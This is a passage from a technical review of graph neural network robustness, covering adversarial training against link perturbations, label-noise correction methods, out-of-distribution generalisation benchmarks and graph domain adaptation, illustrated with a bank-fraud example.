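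This was hard to see because all eight earlier studies that Gosch and colleagues reviewed were transductive, meaning the model had access to the clean test nodes during training. In that setting, a developer could get perfect robustness by storing the clean graph and using it in place of any later graph. This would be useless for a bank whose graph gains new accounts every day.

Gosch and colleagues adversarially trained a flexible GNN in the transductive setting, and its accuracy stayed almost constant under severe attack. The GNN had learned to match each node's features to the node's pseudo-label from the clean graph, and it ignored the links. Gosch and colleagues therefore removed all validation and test nodes from the training graph and added them only for evaluation.

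### Letting the model choose how far to look

A GCN combines neighbours by a fixed rule, so training can do little to reduce the influence of forged links. Gosch and colleagues used models with learnable diffusion, mainly one called GPRGNN. It first computes scores $H$ from each node's own features. It then spreads them over the graph and learns how much each distance should count:

$$Z = \sum_{k=0}^{K} \gamma_k\, L^k H$$

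Here $L$ is the table of links scaled by degree, $L^k H$ contains the scores after $k$ rounds of spreading, and $K$ is the total number of rounds, which was 10 in the experiments. Training sets the weights $\gamma_k$, which may be negative.

The four accounts show why this can help. Suppose each account's initial score is its number of transfers, each round of spreading takes a plain average, and the weights for zero, one and two rounds are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Fraudster D's final score is 0.6 × 10 + 0.2 × 6.5 + 0.2 × 5.25 = 8.35. If D pays A, the score falls to 7.78, still well above the threshold of 5. With a single layer of averaging, the same payment lowered D's score to 4.67, and D escaped detection.

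With the same flexibility, training can set $\gamma_0$ to 1 and all the other weights to zero, so that the model does not use the graph. Whether this happens depends on the attacks used in training.

### Limits for each node

Most attacks on whole graphs have been limited only by a budget for the total number of changed links. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* notes that a 5% budget on Cora allows 263 changed links, which the attacker may concentrate on a few nodes. The average node has about four links. Gosch and colleagues found that many successfully attacked nodes had more links changed than they originally had. Such changes often alter a node's correct label, so training against them teaches a model to be over-robust.

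On a small social network, a GPRGNN trained against attacks limited only by the total number of link changes learned to ignore the links almost entirely. On Citeseer, its weights $\gamma_k$ resembled those that earlier researchers had found for graphs with uninformative links.

Gosch and colleagues therefore added a per-node limit to PR-BCD, the attack that searches random blocks of node pairs. Their version, LR-BCD, goes through the candidate changes from most to least harmful and accepts each one only if the total budget and the limits of both nodes allow it. Sorting the candidates takes little computation, so the attack still works on large graphs. For most datasets, they limited the changes at each node to half its degree, rounded down.

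That limit is strict for nodes with few links. D has one link, so its limit is zero, which rules out the payment to A that let D escape. The limit keeps the training attacks from rewriting whole neighbourhoods, but it also excludes one of the easiest moves for a new fraudulent account.

The table shows accuracy on Citeseer when the attacker could change a number of links equal to 25% of the target nodes' links. The attacks were adaptive, and adversarial training used a 20% budget.

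| Model | Clean | Attack with node limits | Attack without node limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 72.0% | 45.3% | 38.0% |
| GCN, adversarial training with node limits | 71.8% | 56.2% | 46.1% |
| GPRGNN | 74.2% | 50.8% | 45.9% |
| Soft-Median-GDC | 72.9% | 61.5% | 52.6% |
| GPRGNN, adversarial training with node limits | 73.7% | 70.1% | 60.9% |
| GPRGNN, adversarial training without node limits | 72.6% | 68.5% | 64.3% |

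Under the attack with node limits, adversarial training alone added 10.9 points to the GCN's accuracy, learnable diffusion alone added 5.5, and the two together added 24.8. The share of nodes with both a correct prediction and a smoothing certificate against three added links also rose, from 1.7% for the GCN to 69.1%.

Each of the two adversarially trained GPRGNNs did best against the kind of attack it was trained on. A developer who misjudges what attackers can do will therefore lose some of the protection.

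The gains extended to other graphs. On PubMed, accuracy under the attack with node limits rose from 52.8% for a GCN to 74.7%. On Squirrel, where homophily is low, it rose from 15.8% to 33.8%, but accuracy on the clean graph fell from 42.0% to 37.8%. On ogbn-arxiv, training against a 10% budget doubled the number of changes needed to push GPRGNN's accuracy below that of a network that doesn't use links. This result is better than those of most defences tested in 2022, and it was measured under adaptive attacks. The tests covered only links changed after training, so they provide little evidence about wrong labels or faulty sensors.

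### Missing links and faulty measurements

Random and targeted perturbations can have very different effects, because only targeted ones are chosen to exploit a model's weak points. *Unifying Adversarial Perturbation for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) nonetheless treats them as two forms of the same problem.

Randomly missing links do surprisingly little harm, as with the graph attention network that lost half its edges, because the remaining links are as likely as before to join nodes of the same class. Misrecorded links do more harm because they lower that likelihood. If a fifth of the links in the CSBM with a homophily of 0.8 now lead to random nodes, half of those join nodes of different classes, and the homophily falls to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.74.

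*Hierarchical Uncertainty-Aware Graph Neural Network* (2025) tested the effect of randomly rewiring 20% of Cora's edges. A GCN's accuracy fell from 81.5% to 69.5%, GNNGuard's from 83.9% to 77.8%, and that of the paper's own model, HU-GNN, from 84.9% to 81.9%. Similarity filters can evidently help against random changes too. However, this GCN may have been unusually fragile. It scored only 55.3% after a meta-gradient attack on 5% of edges, whereas *β-GNN* (Aslan, Wiesner and colleagues, 2025) reported 74.8% for a GCN after an attack on 10%.

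Averaging shrinks independent measurement errors, but if all the sensors share one badly calibrated reference, the resulting error stays the same however many neighbours the model averages.

### Wrong labels

*NoisyGL* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) compared 17 methods for handling wrong labels on eight graphs. Seven were general and ten were designed for graphs. It corrupted the training and validation labels and tested on correct ones.

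They used two kinds of error. With uniform noise, a label is wrong with probability $\epsilon$, and each of the other $c - 1$ classes is equally likely to replace it. With pair noise, all the errors for a class go to one particular other class. This is the accuracy of an ordinary GCN on Cora:

| Wrong labels | Uniform noise | Pair noise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.7% | 80.7% |
| 10% | 78.6% | 76.4% |
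| 30% | 71.1% | 65.4% |
| 50% | 54.4% | 44.2% |

In Cora, which has seven classes, uniform noise that corrupts half the labels leaves 50% of each class's nodes with the correct label and gives about 8% to each of the six wrong labels. Under pair noise at the same rate, the other 50% all get the same wrong label, so it is impossible to tell from the labels alone which is right. Unreported fraud resembles pair noise because nearly all the errors label fraudulent cases as honest.

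Wrong labels also reduce accuracy on neighbouring nodes. With 30% uniform noise on Cora, the GCN correctly classified 80.8% of unlabelled papers with a correctly labelled neighbour, 72.0% of those with no labelled neighbour and 51.6% of those with a wrongly labelled neighbour. In a network of Amazon photo products, where the average node has 31 links, the corresponding figures were 92.2%, 89.8% and 87.0%. A node with many neighbours usually has some correct labels nearby to offset a wrong one.

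NRGNN, one of the graph methods, uses this by linking unlabelled nodes to labelled ones with similar features. On Cora, it correctly classified 78.8% of the papers with a wrongly labelled neighbour. But no graph method, including NRGNN, beat the plain GCN on every graph. On Flickr, a social network with low homophily, none of the ten did.

Most of the general methods gave no clear improvement. Some try to estimate how often each class is mislabeled as each other class, but these graphs had too few labels for that. The running time of the graph methods also varied widely. RNCGLN, one of these methods, took nearly 3,000 times as long as a GCN on DBLP, a network of research authors.

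Wang and colleagues acknowledged that real errors are more complicated, because some items are harder to label than others. For example, a carefully hidden fraud is more likely to go unreported than a clumsy one. *Delving into Instance-Dependent Label Noise in Graph Data* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) has since introduced a benchmark for errors that depend on the item.

### Correcting labels with a few trusted nodes

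A bank may have thousands of doubtful labels and a few dozen that experts have checked. *DeGLIF for Label Noise Robust Node Classification using GNNs* (Kumar and Hemachandra, 2025) uses the checked labels to find mistakes in the rest. If the model would do better on the checked nodes without a certain training node, that node's label is probably wrong.

Retraining the model once for every node would take too long. DeGLIF instead estimates the effect of removing a node with an influence function. For ordinary data, removing training item $z$ changes the weights by approximately

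$$I(-z) = \frac{1}{n} H^{-1} \nabla_\theta L(z, \hat\theta)$$

Here $n$ is the number of training items, $\nabla_\theta L$ is the gradient of the error on $z$ at the trained weights $\hat\theta$, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training error. In a graph, removing a node also removes its links and changes its neighbours' values, so the full formula includes a correction for those changes. Multiplying the result by the gradient of the error on a trusted node $v$ estimates how much that error would change:

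$$I_{\text{up}}(-z, v) = \nabla_\theta L(v, \hat\theta)^\top I(-z)$$

The method has four steps:

1. Train a GNN on the doubtful labels.
2. Estimate how removing each training node would change the error on each trusted node.
3. If removal would reduce the total error by more than a threshold, replace the node's label with the most probable other class according to the model.
4. Train a new GNN on the corrected labels.

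Suppose removing a node would reduce the error by 0.02 on each of 30 trusted nodes and raise it by 0.01 on each of 20 others. The total error would fall by 0.4, so with a threshold of 0.1, DeGLIF would relabel the node. A second version, which counts only how many trusted nodes the error would fall on, was usually less accurate.

Kumar and Hemachandra tested DeGLIF on Cora with 50 trusted nodes and about 1,200 training labels. With half the labels wrong under uniform noise, DeGLIF reached 80.5% accuracy, compared with 59.1% for a GCN and 77.6% for the best competing method. Under pair noise, it reached only 51.8%, compared with 43.7% for the GCN. With 5% of labels wrong, its gain over the GCN was less than one percentage point.

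DeGLIF sometimes replaces a wrong label with another wrong one. Under uniform noise, it chose the correct replacement for 79% of the wrong labels it identified when 10% of labels were wrong, and for 58% when half were. The comparison with other methods also somewhat favours DeGLIF, since most of them were not designed to learn from trusted nodes. On a two-class version of Cora with 35% of labels wrong, DeGLIF's accuracy rose from 74.9% with about 10 trusted nodes to 80.0% with about 100.

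The matrix $H$ is the main computational burden. A GCN with 16 hidden units has about 23,000 weights on Cora, so $H$ has about 530 million entries. DeGLIF took 68 seconds on Cora, while the other methods took between 5 and 25 seconds. On the much larger ogbn-arxiv, DeGLIF finished in 23 minutes, whereas five competing methods ran out of memory.

### A weight that can reveal damage

DeGLIF looks for individual mistakes. Aslan and colleagues instead estimate how far to trust the links as a whole. Their β-GNN combines any GNN with an ordinary neural network that uses only node features:

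$$\hat{y} = \beta\, \hat{y}_{\text{GNN}} + (1 - \beta)\, \hat{y}_{\text{features}}$$

The model learns the weight $\beta$, a single number, during training. If forged links make the GNN less accurate, $\beta$ should fall, making the model rely more on the features. Changing $\beta$ has no effect where the two networks give the same prediction, so training adjusts it using only the nodes on which they differ.

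After the meta-gradient attack changed 20% of Cora's edges, a GCN reached 58.7% accuracy and the features-only network 63.3%. A β-GNN, which combines the two, reached 68.6%, so the damaged graph still contributed useful information. On PubMed, after Nettack made five changes per target, a GCN reached 68.9% and a β-GNN 83.1%. The features-only network reached 85.8%, so dropping the graph would have given slightly better accuracy. On the two Wikipedia networks with low homophily, β-GNN brought little improvement. All the attacks changed only links, and none was adapted to the combined model.

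A developer could also use the value of $\beta$ to detect damaged data early in training. On PubMed, the value differed clearly between levels of damage from the meta-gradient attack. The signal failed for a graph attention network under Nettack, even though the combined model was much more accurate than the network alone. Aslan and colleagues acknowledge that the values for clean and damaged graphs can overlap.

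Interpreting $\beta$ also requires a value from clean data for comparison, because a low $\beta$ could mean either that someone has tampered with the links or that the links never carried much information about the classes. A bank that has always trained on flawed records would have no such value.

### Learning what realistic errors look like

Most of these experiments corrupt links, features or labels separately, but one mistake can cause others. For example, a customer's false occupation might lead a platform to recommend the wrong contacts, and an analyst who relies on the same profile might then assign the wrong label. *Training Robust Graph Neural Networks by Modeling Noise Dependencies* (Yoon and colleagues, 2025) includes this chain in its model of the data. Its method, DA-GNN, learns how errors in features spread to links and labels. DA-GNN outperformed earlier methods on both this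 kind of noise and the usual independent kinds. The paper's new benchmark data simulate the chain of errors, so they do not measure how often it occurs in real records.

In the NetSafe project, Tong and He plan to go further by learning which perturbations are realistic and estimating how confident they can be in the answer. They also plan to develop a new measure of how sensitive a GNN is to such perturbations, and new training algorithms based on that measure. These were aims when they presented the project in 2025. The new result they reported was Matcha, which adapts a trained model to a graph with different link patterns.

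## Training for graphs unlike the training graph (2021 to 2026)

Adversarial training and label correction deal with damage to a graph the developer already has. Under dataset shift, the model may have to handle nodes or graphs that the developer has no examples of. *A Survey of Deep Graph Learning under Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) calls this task "generalisation" and distinguishes it from "adaptation", where the developer already has data from the target graph.

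### Labels from one corner of the graph

Shift can occur inside a single graph. Fewer than one in a hundred accounts may be abusive, so analysts looking for them rarely pick accounts at random. They follow leads, and the accounts they label tend to resemble one another. Zhu, Ponomareva and colleagues (2021) imitated this on citation networks in *Shift-Robust GNNs*. They picked papers at random, used personalised PageRank to find nearby papers, and labelled those of the same class.

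Their method, SR-GNN, compares the labelled nodes with a random sample of all nodes, whose labels it does not need:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \beta_i\, \ell(y_i, z_i) + \lambda\, d(Z_{\text{train}}, Z_{\text{random}})$$

Here $M$ is the number of labelled nodes, $\ell$ is the error on one of them and $z_i$ is its representation. The penalty $d$ grows as the two groups' representations move apart. It compares their averages, their spread and three further measures of shape. The weights $\beta_i$ make under-represented nodes count more. Suppose 80 of 100 labelled accounts come from one city, but only half of all accounts do. Weighting those 80 by 0.625 and the other 20 by 2.5 restores the balance.

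| Accuracy | Cora | Citeseer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, random labels | 80.8% | 70.3% | 79.8% |
| GCN, clustered labels | 67.6% | 62.7% | 60.6% |
| GCN with the penalty, clustered labels | 69.6% | 64.7% | 67.0% |
| APPNP, clustered labels | 71.3% | 63.4% | 63.4% |
| SR-GNN, clustered labels | 73.5% | 67.1% | 71.3% |

Zhu and colleagues report that SR-GNN recovered at least 40% of the lost accuracy, but they were comparing a GCN with a version of SR-GNN built on APPNP, a PageRank-based model. Clustered labels already harmed APPNP less than the GCN on all three graphs. Adding the penalty to the GCN itself recovered 15% of the loss on Cora, 26% on Citeseer and 33% on PubMed.

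The method also assumes that a given representation implies the same class everywhere in the graph. If fraud outside the labelled part of the graph looks different, making the two groups' representations similar won't reveal it.

### From small graphs to large ones

A GNN can run on a graph of any size, but its answers may be wrong on sizes that were not in its training data. *From Local Structures to Size Generalization in Graph Neural Networks* (Yehudai, Fetaya and colleagues, 2020) showed that this can happen even when the task is to count edges.

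Suppose a model counts a graph's edges by computing $w_1 d + w_2$ for each node, where $d$ is the node's degree, and adding up the results. The correct weights are $w_1 = 1/2$ and $w_2 = 0$, since each edge has two ends. If all the training graphs are rings, every node has degree 2 and the number of edges equals the number of nodes. Any weights with $2w_1 + w_2 = 1$ give perfect results on these graphs, including $w_1 = 0$ and $w_2 = 1$, which just counts nodes. On ten nodes that all link to one another, the node-counting model would output 10 instead of 45. A standard penalty on the squares of the weights would favour $w_1 = 0.4$ and $w_2 = 0.2$, which gives 38 on the same graph.

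Yehudai and colleagues generalised the point using $d$-patterns, their term for everything a GNN with $d$ layers can detect around a node. In a graph without features, a node's 1-pattern is its degree, and its 2-pattern adds its neighbours' degrees. They proved that a GNN with a few extra layers can give any chosen output for each pattern. So if every large graph contains patterns that the small ones lack, some GNN solves the task perfectly on small graphs and fails badly on large ones.

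The proof does not show that training leads to such a GNN, so the researchers tested this on random graphs. They used the outputs of a fixed GNN as the correct answers, so a perfect solution existed. They trained on graphs of 40 to 50 nodes, with each pair of nodes linked with probability 0.3, and tested on graphs of up to 150 nodes. When the link probability stayed the same, the error grew with graph size because larger graphs had higher degrees. It grew much less when they lowered the probability to keep degrees constant. On test graphs of 100 nodes, the error was lowest at a probability of 0.15, which gives an average degree of about 15, as in a 50-node training graph. Most of the increase in error therefore came from the change in local structure.

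Models trained on the smaller half of the graphs in seven real datasets of molecules, proteins and social networks averaged 70.0% accuracy on small graphs and 63.5% on the largest tenth. Differences in local patterns explain these results only partly. Small and large graphs differed in local patterns about equally in NCI1 (molecules) and D&D (proteins), yet accuracy on the large graphs fell by 9.6 points in NCI1 and rose by 5.2 in D&D.

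### Penalising uneven performance

Most methods for unknown target graphs assume invariance, meaning that some part of the data predicts the label equally well in every environment. Other parts may predict the label in one environment but not in another. An environment is the conditions under which data arise, such as a country, a year or a laboratory.

Wu, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Handling Distribution Shifts on Graphs*, used a simple model of a citation network to show why ordinary training, which minimises the average error, picks up such clues. A paper's field depends on where it and its neighbours appeared, which is a stable clue. The field in turn affects the paper's citation index, but by an amount that varies between environments with standard deviation $\sigma$. Ordinary training gives the two clues these weights:

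$$\theta_{\text{stable}} = \frac{1+\sigma^2}{2+\sigma^2}, \qquad \theta_{\text{unstable}} = \frac{1}{2+\sigma^2}$$

With $\sigma = 1$, the weights are 0.67 and 0.33. With $\sigma = 0.1$, they are almost equal, so the model relies more on the unstable clue when the training environments differ less. The weights that work in every environment are 1 and 0, and Wu and colleagues proved that minimising the variance of the error across environments leads to them.

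A developer with one graph has only one environment. Their method, EERM (Explore-to-Extrapolate Risk Minimization), therefore creates $K$ edited copies of the graph and minimises

$$\text{Var}(L_1, \dots, L_K) + \frac{\beta}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} L_k$$

Here $L_k$ is the model's error on copy $k$, and $\beta$ weights the average error. Separate generators add and delete links to make the variance as large as possible. This resembles adversarial training, except that adversarial training maximizes the error itself.

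Suppose one model has errors of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7 on three copies, and another has 0.35 on each. The first has the lower average, 0.30. But its variance is 0.08, so with $\beta = 1$ its EERM score is 0.38, which is worse than the second model's 0.35.

In one test, the researchers trained models on computer-science papers from before 2011 and tested them on later ones. For papers from 2018 to 2020, EERM raised the accuracy of GPRGNN, the model with learnable diffusion, from 41.5% to 44.9%. The results were much weaker on Facebook networks from different universities, where EERM's accuracy on a two-class task ranged from 50.6% to 56.7%, little better than chance. On a network of Bitcoin transactions, EERM had better average scores than ordinary training, but both got worse after a dark market shut down, an event that nothing in the training data could have prepared a model for.

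### Finding the part that determines the label

In graph classification, the stable clue may be one piece of the graph, such as the group of atoms that gives a molecule a certain property. *Learning Causally Invariant Representations for Out-of-Distribution Generalization on Graphs* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) introduced CIGA, a method based on this idea. One GNN selects a subgraph, and a second predicts the label from that subgraph alone.

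The difficulty is that a misleading piece can also predict the label in training. Suppose the task is to recognise graphs that contain a house-shaped pattern, and most of the training examples also contain a hexagon. The hexagon is then a useful shortcut until the model meets houses without one. CIGA looks for the piece that graphs of the same class have most in common:

$$\max \ I(\hat{G}_c; Y) \quad \text{where} \quad \hat{G}_c \ \text{maximises} \ I(\hat{G}_c; \tilde{G}_c \mid Y)$$

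Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. $\hat{G}_c$ is the piece selected from one graph, and $\tilde{G}_c$ is the piece selected from another graph of the same class. Every graph in the house class contains a house, but not all contain a hexagon. This version needs a limit on the size of the piece, or the model could select the entire graph. A second version removes the limit by also rewarding how well the discarded remainder predicts the label, as long as it predicts no better than the selected piece.

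Chen and colleagues proved that both versions find the part that determines the label under certain conditions. One condition is that this part varies no more within a class than the misleading part does. If the houses varied but nearly all came with the same hexagon, the method could choose the wrong part.

On artificial graphs with the strongest bias, CIGA raised accuracy from 49.6% to 63.4%, compared with 88.7% when training and test data came from the same distribution. On real drug data, it produced only small gains in ROC-AUC (the chance that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one).

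| Drug data, ROC-AUC | Ordinary training | CIGA | Without any shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| New laboratory tests | 71.8% | 73.2% | 85.6% |
| New molecular frameworks | 68.9% | 69.7% | 84.7% |
| Different molecule sizes | 66.7% | 67.8% | 85.8% |

CIGA beat all the other methods in these tests, yet closed only 5% to 10% of the gap that the shift had opened.

An atom or link can carry both stable and misleading information, so a method that selects it may bring in both. *Generative Risk Minimization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization on Graphs* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) proposes generating a new version of the graph instead. The new version keeps every node but gives each one new features, and gives each pair of nodes a link weight between 0 and 1. Training rewards a version that predicts the label, and penalises complexity and information about the environment. The correct version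 is unknown, so the method uses the label as a stand-in for it. A generated graph that predicts the training labels through a shortcut would therefore also score well on that part of the objective.

### Why one graph is not enough

The main objection to these methods is that training data from one environment cannot show which clues are stable. Suppose every fraudster in a bank's graph makes many transfers, all at night. A rule based on the number of transfers then fits as well as one based on their timing. If fraudsters in the next country work by day, only the first rule still works, but the original graph gives no reason to prefer it.

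Wu and colleagues and Chen and colleagues, who are on opposite sides of the argument, both write that the problem is impossible to solve without assumptions. EERM's edited copies do not remove this difficulty, because the generators change links but leave every node's own features and label alone. No copy can therefore show what happens when night-time transfers stop indicating fraud.

One response is to use the information many datasets already contain about where each graph came from, as Gui, Liu and colleagues (2023) do in *Joint Learning of Label and Environment Causal Independence for Graph Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. Their method, LECI, trains one extra network to predict the environment from the selected piece, and another to predict the label from the remainder. It trains the selector to make both networks fail. If the first network could predict which laboratory had tested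 a molecule, the selected piece would still contain something specific to that laboratory. The environment records provide evidence that data from a single environment lacks, but the recorded environments have to differ in the same way as the future one. For example, records from ten laboratories that all tested small molecules would provide little information about large ones.

A second response is to specify the possible shifts in advance. *GraphMETRO* (2023) assumes that any shift is a mixture of a limited set of random graph transformations, and it trains expert models for them. This avoids inferring environments from the source graph, but there is no reason to expect the method to work on shifts that the transformations don't cover.

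*Quantifying Distributional Invariance in Causal Subgraph for IRM-Free Graph Generalization* (Qiu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that needs no environment labels. The researchers argue that the part of a graph that determines the label should change least between environments, and they estimate this change from the norm, or length, of the vector that represents that part. A trained network responds mostly to a few directions in its input, so unfamiliar inputs can produce shorter vectors. For example, if a layer passes on only the first of two numbers, the familiar input (3, 0) keeps its length of 3, while the unfamiliar input (0, 3) shrinks to zero. In their experiments, norms and accuracy both fell as they randomly rewired more edges. Their method therefore selects the subgraph with a large norm.

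Qiu and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on two benchmarks. Their theorem that the label-determining part shifts least is weaker support, because they had already assumed that environments mainly affect the rest of the graph. A large norm also shows only that an input resembles the training data, and an irrelevant ring that appeared in every training molecule would resemble it too.

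### The GOOD benchmark

By 2022, researchers had several specialised methods but no common test that covered both nodes and whole graphs. In *GOOD*, Gui, Li and colleagues (2022) assembled 11 datasets and shifted them along 17 properties, such as molecule size, publication year and node degree. For each property, they made one version without a shift, one with a covariate shift and one with a concept shift, for a total of 51. A concept shift changes how the inputs relate to the label, while a covariate shift changes only the inputs.

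The benchmark's coloured handwritten digits show how the covariate and concept tests differ. In the covariate test, the training digits have five colours and the test digits have a new one. In the concept test, each colour usually goes with one digit in training but with no particular digit in testing. Shape determines the digit in both, so a model could in principle solve either. The benchmark therefore does not cover cases where the real cause of the label changes.

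Gui and colleagues compared ordinary training with nine specialised methods, including EERM and SR-GNN. The table gives scores out of 100, and its last column shows whichever specialised method did best on that test:

| Data and property | Shift | Ordinary training, familiar data | Ordinary training, shifted data | Best specialised method, shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV drug candidates, framework | Covariate | 82.8 | 69.6 | 70.8 |
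| HIV drug candidates, size | Covariate | 83.7 | 59.9 | 60.1 |
| HIV drug candidates, size | Concept | 88.1 | 63.3 | 72.6 |
| Artificial graphs, size | Covariate | 92.3 | 51.7 | 52.7 |
| Cora, degree | Covariate | 72.3 | 56.3 | 58.2 |
| Computer-science papers, year | Covariate | 72.7 | 71.1 | 71.3 |
| University web pages, university | Covariate | 38.3 | 14.3 | 24.6 |

The shifts reduced performance far more than the specialised methods improved it. In five of the seven rows, the best method gained less than two points, and a developer would not know in advance which method would be best. DIR, which selects subgraphs, gained more than nine points on the concept shift in molecule size but did worse than ordinary training on the covariate shift in the same property.

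Some tests on artificial graphs were demanding. *Score-based Conditional Out-of-Distribution Augmentation for Graph Covariate Shift* (2024) reports that the training graphs had 6 to 45 nodes and the test graphs had 68 to 155.

The two methods with the most wins were not designed for graphs. GroupDRO, which concentrates on the environment with the highest error, won 8 of the 34 tests with a shift. VREx, which penalises variation in error between recorded environments, won 7. EERM applies much the same penalty to environments it creates itself. It beat ordinary training in three of the ten tests it completed, tied in one and lost in six. It ran out of memory on the computer-science papers.

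SR-GNN did worse than ordinary training in all seven node-level tests of covariate shift. But the setting did not suit it, because it had to match the training data to validation data that differed from the test data.

The choice of validation data sometimes mattered more than the training method. For the concept shift in molecule size, ordinary training scored 44.8 when the researchers chose the model on validation data similar to the training data, and 63.3 when they chose it on shifted data. That gain of 18.5 points is about twice what the training method DIR then added.

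*Evaluating Robustness and Uncertainty of Graph Models Under Structural Distributional Shifts* (2023) later criticised how GOOD creates its shifts. Separating covariate shift from concept shift cleanly requires artificial graphs, added features or a careful selection of real examples. The paper instead splits existing graphs by their structure, leaving the data unchanged. This works on any dataset but does not separate the two kinds of shift.

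### Nodes that change class

A model can also fail because individual nodes change class while the graph as a whole stays much the same. For example, honest accounts may turn fraudulent as often as fraudulent ones close. *Chasing Label Shifters* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) studies this with dynamic GNNs, which process a series of snapshots of one graph. It introduces three datasets: researchers who change field, readers who switch between mostly real and mostly fake news, and listeners whose main genre changes.

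All seven dynamic GNNs tested were less accurate on nodes that had just changed class than on other nodes. When they misclassified one of these nodes, they usually predicted its old class. Among the music listeners, who had five possible classes, up to 76% of these errors were predictions of the old class, compared with the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly over the four wrong classes.

The cause is message passing. Suppose an honest account and its three neighbours each make 2 transfers a day. The account then turns fraudulent and makes 10. After one layer of averaging, its value is (10 + 2 + 2 + 2) / 4 = 4, still below the threshold of 5 from the earlier example. Kim and colleagues call this embedding inertia. As this explanation predicts, the misclassified nodes had fewer neighbours in their new class and had previously had more in their old class.

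EERM did not solve the problem. The researchers' own addition, CHASE, works with any dynamic GNN. During training, it pulls the representation of a changed node towards its new class, most strongly when few neighbours belong to that class. It also estimates the probability that a node has changed, and gives the classifier this estimate along with the node's own features before any averaging and the previous prediction.

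| Accuracy | Researchers | News readers | Music listeners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of nodes that change class per snapshot | 2.6% | 4.1% | 18.8% |
| GCN, changed nodes | 71.8% | 52.8% | 46.3% |
| EERM, changed nodes | 73.6% | 52.5% | 44.0% |
| GCN-GRU, changed nodes | 63.9% | 58.2% | 50.1% |
| GCN-GRU with CHASE, changed nodes | 82.3% | 70.1% | 80.1% |
| GCN-GRU, unchanged nodes | 97.0% | 78.3% | 79.5% |
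| GCN-GRU with CHASE, unchanged nodes | 96.3% | 87.7% | 93.7% |

GCN-GRU is a GCN with a memory of earlier snapshots. Adding the estimated probability of change produced the largest gain, raising accuracy on changed music listeners from 62.2% to 76.5%.

Overall accuracy can hide both the problem and the improvement. Among the researchers, CHASE raised accuracy by 18.4 points for the few who changed field and lowered it by 0.7 points for everyone else, so overall accuracy fell by about 0.2 points. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how harmful it is to miss a change. Missing one may do a lot of harm among news readers, because the contacts of someone who had recently switched to fake news were twice as likely to switch as the contacts of a long-standing fake-news reader.

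CHASE treats a change as a single event, although many changes are gradual. It counts a reader whose share of fake news rises from 10% to 49% as unchanged, and gives no warning until that share passes 50%.

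## Adapting a model when both graphs are available (2019 to 2026)

A bank that buys an online lender can train a model on both its own labelled graph and the lender's unlabelled one. This is called domain adaptation, and it uses more information than methods for unknown graphs, which don't have access to the second graph during training. Most domain adaptation methods assume that the two graphs have the same classes, which would be false if the lender suffered a type of fraud that the bank had never seen.

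### What limits the error on the target graph

Most of the theory starts from a bound that Liu and Ding (2024), in *Beyond Generalization*, trace to work by Ben-David and colleagues in 2006. Without a term for limited sample size, it is

$$\epsilon_T(h) \leq \epsilon_S(h) + d(S, T) + \omega, \qquad \omega = \min_{h'} \big( \epsilon_S(h') + \epsilon_T(h') \big)$$

Here $\epsilon_S(h)$ and $\epsilon_T(h)$ are the errors of model $h$ on the source and target graphs, and $d(S,T)$ is a distance between the two distributions. The last term, $\omega$, is the lowest total error that any single model could achieve on both graphs. If the source error is 0.05, $d(S,T)$ is 0.10 and $\omega$ is 0.02, the target error is at most 0.17, or 17%.

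A developer can estimate the first two terms without target labels, but not $\omega$. Suppose one kind of account makes up a tenth of each graph and is fraudulent at the bank but honest at the lender. A model that gives these accounts the same label in both graphs misclassifies them in one, so $\omega$ is at least 0.10 however small the other two terms become.

### Making the two graphs look alike

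Early methods tried to shrink the distance by adversarial training. DANE did this in 2019 and UDA-GCN in 2020. Three networks train together. A GNN turns each node into a representation, a classifier predicts the labels of the source nodes, and a discriminator $q$ guesses which graph each representation $h$ came from. The GNN tries to help the classifier and mislead the discriminator:

$$\min_q \max_{\text{GNN}} \ -\sum_{u \in S} \log q(h_u) - \sum_{v \in T} \log\big(1 - q(h_v)\big)$$

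Here $q(h)$ is the discriminator's probability that a node belongs to the source graph. If the discriminator can do no better than output 0.5 for every node, it cannot distinguish the two sets of representations, and a classifier trained on one should work on the other. UDA-GCN also runs two graph convolutional networks in parallel, one for local links and one for wider patterns, and combines their outputs with an attention mechanism.

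Other methods add a distance between the source and target graphs to the training error, as SR-GNN does within a single graph. One choice is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance needed to move one set of points onto another. If the source representations are 1 and 2 and the target representations are 3 and 5, the points move by 2 and 3, so the distance is 2.5. GRADE uses the subtree discrepancy, a measure designed for graphs that compares the branching neighbourhoods a GNN processes at each layer.

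In *Structural Re-weighting Improves Graph Domain Adaptation* (2023), Liu, Li and colleagues proved that once the last layer's representations match, also matching earlier layers cannot lower the best achievable source error. Aligning representations is still popular, according to *Learning Adaptive Distribution Alignment with Neural Characteristic Function for Graph Domain Adaptation* (2026).

### Why matching can mislead

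The overall distribution of representations depends on how common each class is:

$$P(h) = \sum_y P(h \mid y)\, P(y)$$

If the class proportions $P(y)$ differ between the graphs, forcing $P(h)$ to match makes $P(h \mid y)$ differ. Suppose one account in a thousand is fraudulent at the bank and one in a hundred at the lender. A model that is perfect on the bank's graph flags one account in a thousand there. If the representations match exactly, it flags one in a thousand at the lender too. It therefore misses at least nine in ten of the fraudulent accounts there, though its accuracy could still be 99.1%.

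Matching can also fail when the class proportions stay the same. Liu and colleagues give an example from the Large Hadron Collider, where each collision that physicists want to study happens alongside others, known as pileup. Nodes are particles, and links join nearby particles. The model classifies each particle as coming from the main collision or from pileup.

Suppose a particle has one neighbour from the main collision and two from pileup. With 30 other collisions, pileup particles are so common that two such neighbours mean little, and the particle probably came from the main collision. With ten other collisions, the same neighbours suggest it came from pileup. A GNN that gives identical neighbourhoods identical representations cannot classify the particle correctly in both cases.

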